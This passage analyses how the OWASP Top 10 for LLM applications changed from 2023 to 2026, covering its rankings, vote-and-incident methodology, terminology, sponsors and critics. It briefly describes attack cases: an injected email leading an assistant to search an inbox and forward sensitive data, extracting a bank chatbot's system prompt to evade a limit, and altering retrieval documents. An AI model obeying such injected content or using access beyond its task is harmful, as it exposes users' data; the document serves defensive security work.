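Critics of the 2023 list had objected that a vote measures what experts worry about, which may differ from what attackers do. Experts can spot a danger before anyone has exploited it, but they can also follow fashion, and a ranking alone doesn't show which has happened. The data gathering in 2024 did not answer this objection. The project's leaders conceded this two years later when, according to ReversingLabs, they wrote that every edition had been based on judgment.

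### How the entries changed

| Rank | 2023 (version 1.1) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| 2 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| 3 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| 4 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| 5 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
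| 6 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| 7 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| 8 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| 9 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| 10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* covered the rise of sensitive information disclosure from sixth place to second. This rise fits the survey, in which privacy came first.

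System Prompt Leakage was new in 2025. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose standing instructions include a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer who gets the chatbot to reveal them can look for a way past the limit. The remedy is to keep passwords and permissions out of the prompt and to enforce the limit in the bank's own systems, where a customer can't get around it by persuading the model. The volunteers added that the leak itself "does not present the real risk", which lies in what the developer put in the prompt or trusted it to do. This is sound advice, but the case for a separate entry is rather weak, since leaking a password in a prompt is also a disclosure of sensitive information.

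Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, the other addition, concerns retrieval-augmented generation. Applications that use this method store documents with their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the documents' meaning. When a user asks a question, the application finds the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's and gives them to the model, so anyone who can alter a stored document can influence the answer. Users had asked for guidance on this method, which OWASP described as a core practice by 2024.

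Model Denial of Service became Unbounded Consumption, which covers runaway costs as well as attacks that make a service unavailable. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that cost matters more when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with other programs. One request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, and an agent that keeps retrying a failed step can exhaust a budget with no attacker involved. A limit on chat messages won't stop this, so Cohen recommended limits on steps, tool calls and spending for each user.

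The 2025 revision removed the separate entries for Insecure Plugin Design and Model Theft, but parts of both remain under other entries. The 2025 text covers plugins, now called "extensions", mainly under Excessive Agency. Copying a model by querying it falls under Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Stealing a model's files from a server fits less easily under that entry.

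The volunteers also revised entries they kept. The malicious email in the excessive agency example now makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker, instead of sending spam. Under prompt injection, the volunteers brought back input filtering as one of seven ways to limit the damage.

### "Vulnerabilities" or "risks"

In 2023, Jason Ross asked whether the entries were "vulnerabilities" or "risks", and the volunteers never quite settled the question. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, and a risk is the possibility of harm, whatever the cause. In the 2025 edition, five entries use "vulnerability" in their section headings and the other five use "risk". The definition of Excessive Agency calls it a vulnerability, but the heading below introduces examples of risks.

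The organisers had asked entry leads for titles that named actual vulnerabilities. "Improper Output Handling" does so, but "Misinformation", which replaced "Overreliance", names a harmful result. OWASP also left old titles in the text, which still distinguished output handling from "Overreliance" and excessive agency from "Insecure Output Handling". A translator working line by line would have found two names for the same entry.

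OWASP mostly uses the word "risks" in its publicity. The word appears in the headline of the November 2024 announcement, and OWASP (2026) describes the latest edition as a guide to "security risks". It is the better word for the list as a whole, because several entries describe consequences or design choices more than flaws a developer could patch.

### Incident data in the 2026 edition

The project published the 2026 edition on its website on 3 August and issued a press release on 2 September. For the first time, incident data counted towards the ranking. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project had collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for automated classifiers to assign them to a type of risk.

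The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incident data for one-quarter. The leaders wanted the data to be able to move an entry by a tier where it differed widely from the vote, without letting one noisy year overturn the vote.

The vote still mattered greatly for prompt injection, which would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OWASP said that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the low count could also mean that practitioners overrate the risk, or that databases record it badly, as Wilson had complained in 2024.

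The published weights don't fully explain the result either. If the project had taken a weighted average of the ranks, an entry ranked first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, behind an entry ranked second on both, which would have scored 2. OWASP found that votes and incidents agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure, so it would probably have taken first place. The project must have combined the two measures differently, perhaps using vote totals in which prompt injection had a large lead.

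By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation low, although it was common in the incident records. It rose only from ninth to seventh, which Invicti, a security vendor, considered "probably still conservative". Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that a confidently wrong answer can now pass directly into other programs without anyone reading it first.

Invicti also mistakenly called excessive agency's rise from sixth to third the biggest move on the list; unbounded consumption rose four places and improper output handling fell five. Patel attributed that fall to the other risks becoming more urgent and did not think output handling had become safer. System Prompt Leakage, which the volunteers renamed "Hidden Context Exposure" and changed in scope, slipped from seventh to eighth.

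The new method is an improvement because readers can now see where expert opinion and recorded incidents disagree. It still doesn't measure how often attacks occur. Companies don't report every incident, and calculating a rate would also require knowing how many LLM applications were in use.

### Evidence of use

There is much better evidence that people know about the list than that they follow it. In a 2024 conference programme, OWASP (2024) claimed "widespread adoption" and interest from companies, government agencies and the media, but this was the project's own account. OWASP also says that it collaborates with the US standards agency NIST, the international standards body ISO and MITRE. The 2026 edition has tables matching its entries to NIST and MITRE frameworks. These help companies that already use those frameworks, but OWASP's volunteers made them, so they aren't an endorsement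 by NIST or MITRE.

The project has grown. OWASP (2025) gave it "flagship" status in March 2025 and renamed it the GenAI Security Project, with the list as one of several publications. The following month, IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond ‘Top 10’* (2025) reported more than 600 contributing experts from over 18 countries. Membership rose from about 5,500 in November 2024 to more than 30,000 in September 2026, though OWASP (2026) specified that the later figure counts members on LinkedIn. Joining a LinkedIn group takes one click, so the number of contributors is more meaningful. OWASP also counted over 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in its first 48 hours. The 2025 edition was translated into at least ten languages, which is another sign of reach and took much more effort than a download.

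Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, an undated online poll, asked which of the 2023 risks most concerned people for the immediate future. Of 169 participants, 40% chose insecure output handling and 29% sensitive information disclosure. Only 13% chose prompt injection, which came seventh. The percentages add up to 178, so participants could apparently choose more than one risk. The participants were self-selected and too few to overturn OWASP's ranking, but the results suggest that prompt injection's first place depends partly on which practitioners vote.

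### Sponsors and vendors

Security companies have been among the list's strongest supporters, and many of them help fund the project. OWASP announced a sponsorship programme alongside the 2025 edition, citing the foundation's limited resources. Eleven companies signed up at the start, including Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Synack and PromptArmor. Trend Micro publishes a guide to the list and says on the same page that it is a Gold Sponsor. F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo joined in 2026.

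The sponsors' praise is weak evidence of the list's quality, because they sell products that protect against the risks it describes. An approving article on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, repeats some of this praise. It quotes a Synack employee who called the list "a critical resource for ethical hackers", words that also appear among the sponsors' statements in OWASP's own press release.

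Some companies also supply content. PromptArmor said that it had contributed its threat research, and the 2025 entry on excessive agency cites a PromptArmor article about Slack's AI. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, is one of the initiative's seven workstream leads. Zenity benefits if enterprises address excessive agency first, and in the 2026 press release Bargury described it as the risk on which experts and incident data agreed most clearly. He said that its new rank "tells enterprises where to start".

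None of this shows that sponsors bought a ranking. People who work on a problem every day often know it best, and Scott Clinton, the project's co-lead, said sponsorship would help keep its guidance "open and neutral". But in a vote with no independent check, shared commercial interests could push a risk up the list without anyone acting in bad faith. Giving incidents a quarter of the weight provides a modest check.

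### Criticism and the project's replies

In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang, who had helped write the previous edition, thought that parts of the new one "could be a lot better" and regretted not having tried to correct its course. But rharang welcomed OWASP's work in the area, on the grounds that something is better than nothing.

Wilson has answered two common complaints about the list, that its entries overlap and that it leaves things out. In exchanges printed in OWASP's newsletter in November 2024, Wilson was not bothered by the overlap, because the document is meant to make people think about risks, not to classify them strictly. The newsletter also described it as a "top list, not an everything list". These replies are fair for a document that raises awareness, but they are less helpful to a company that uses the ten entries as categories for its own records,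 since two analysts could file the same incident under different headings.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objected to the advice on excessive agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it leaves a company less secure. He expected security staff to respond to the 2026 edition by adding more approval steps, but argued that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it varies slightly each time the agent runs. He preferred systems that detect failures quickly and adapt.

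Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, defended the project's approach in the same article. Nobody can guarantee that a model won't be fooled, but a developer can decide exactly which records it can reach. Hayes's argument is the more persuasive one about the list itself, because OWASP advises developers to remove permissions an agent doesn't need, and an agent that repairs code can do its job without access to the customer database. Maccherone's point is stronger against companies that make a person approve every step.

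### Seeparsan's credits after 2023

The 2025 edition has pages for sponsors and supporters but, unlike the 2023 editions, no list of contributors in its table of contents. Wilson and Ads Dawson signed the opening letter as project lead and technical lead, so the absence of Seeparsan's name there is not evidence of how much he contributed. His clearest credit in a later edition is his signed note in the Korean translation.

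OWASP quoted Wilson, Clinton and the sponsors in its press releases for the 2025 and 2026 editions but did not mention Seeparsan. Infosecurity Magazine and ReversingLabs also did not mention him in their reports on the 2026 edition. Such coverage usually focuses on project leads and company executives and gives little attention to translation. Seeparsan's main public appearance in connection with the revision remains the January 2025 podcast in which he presented the list.
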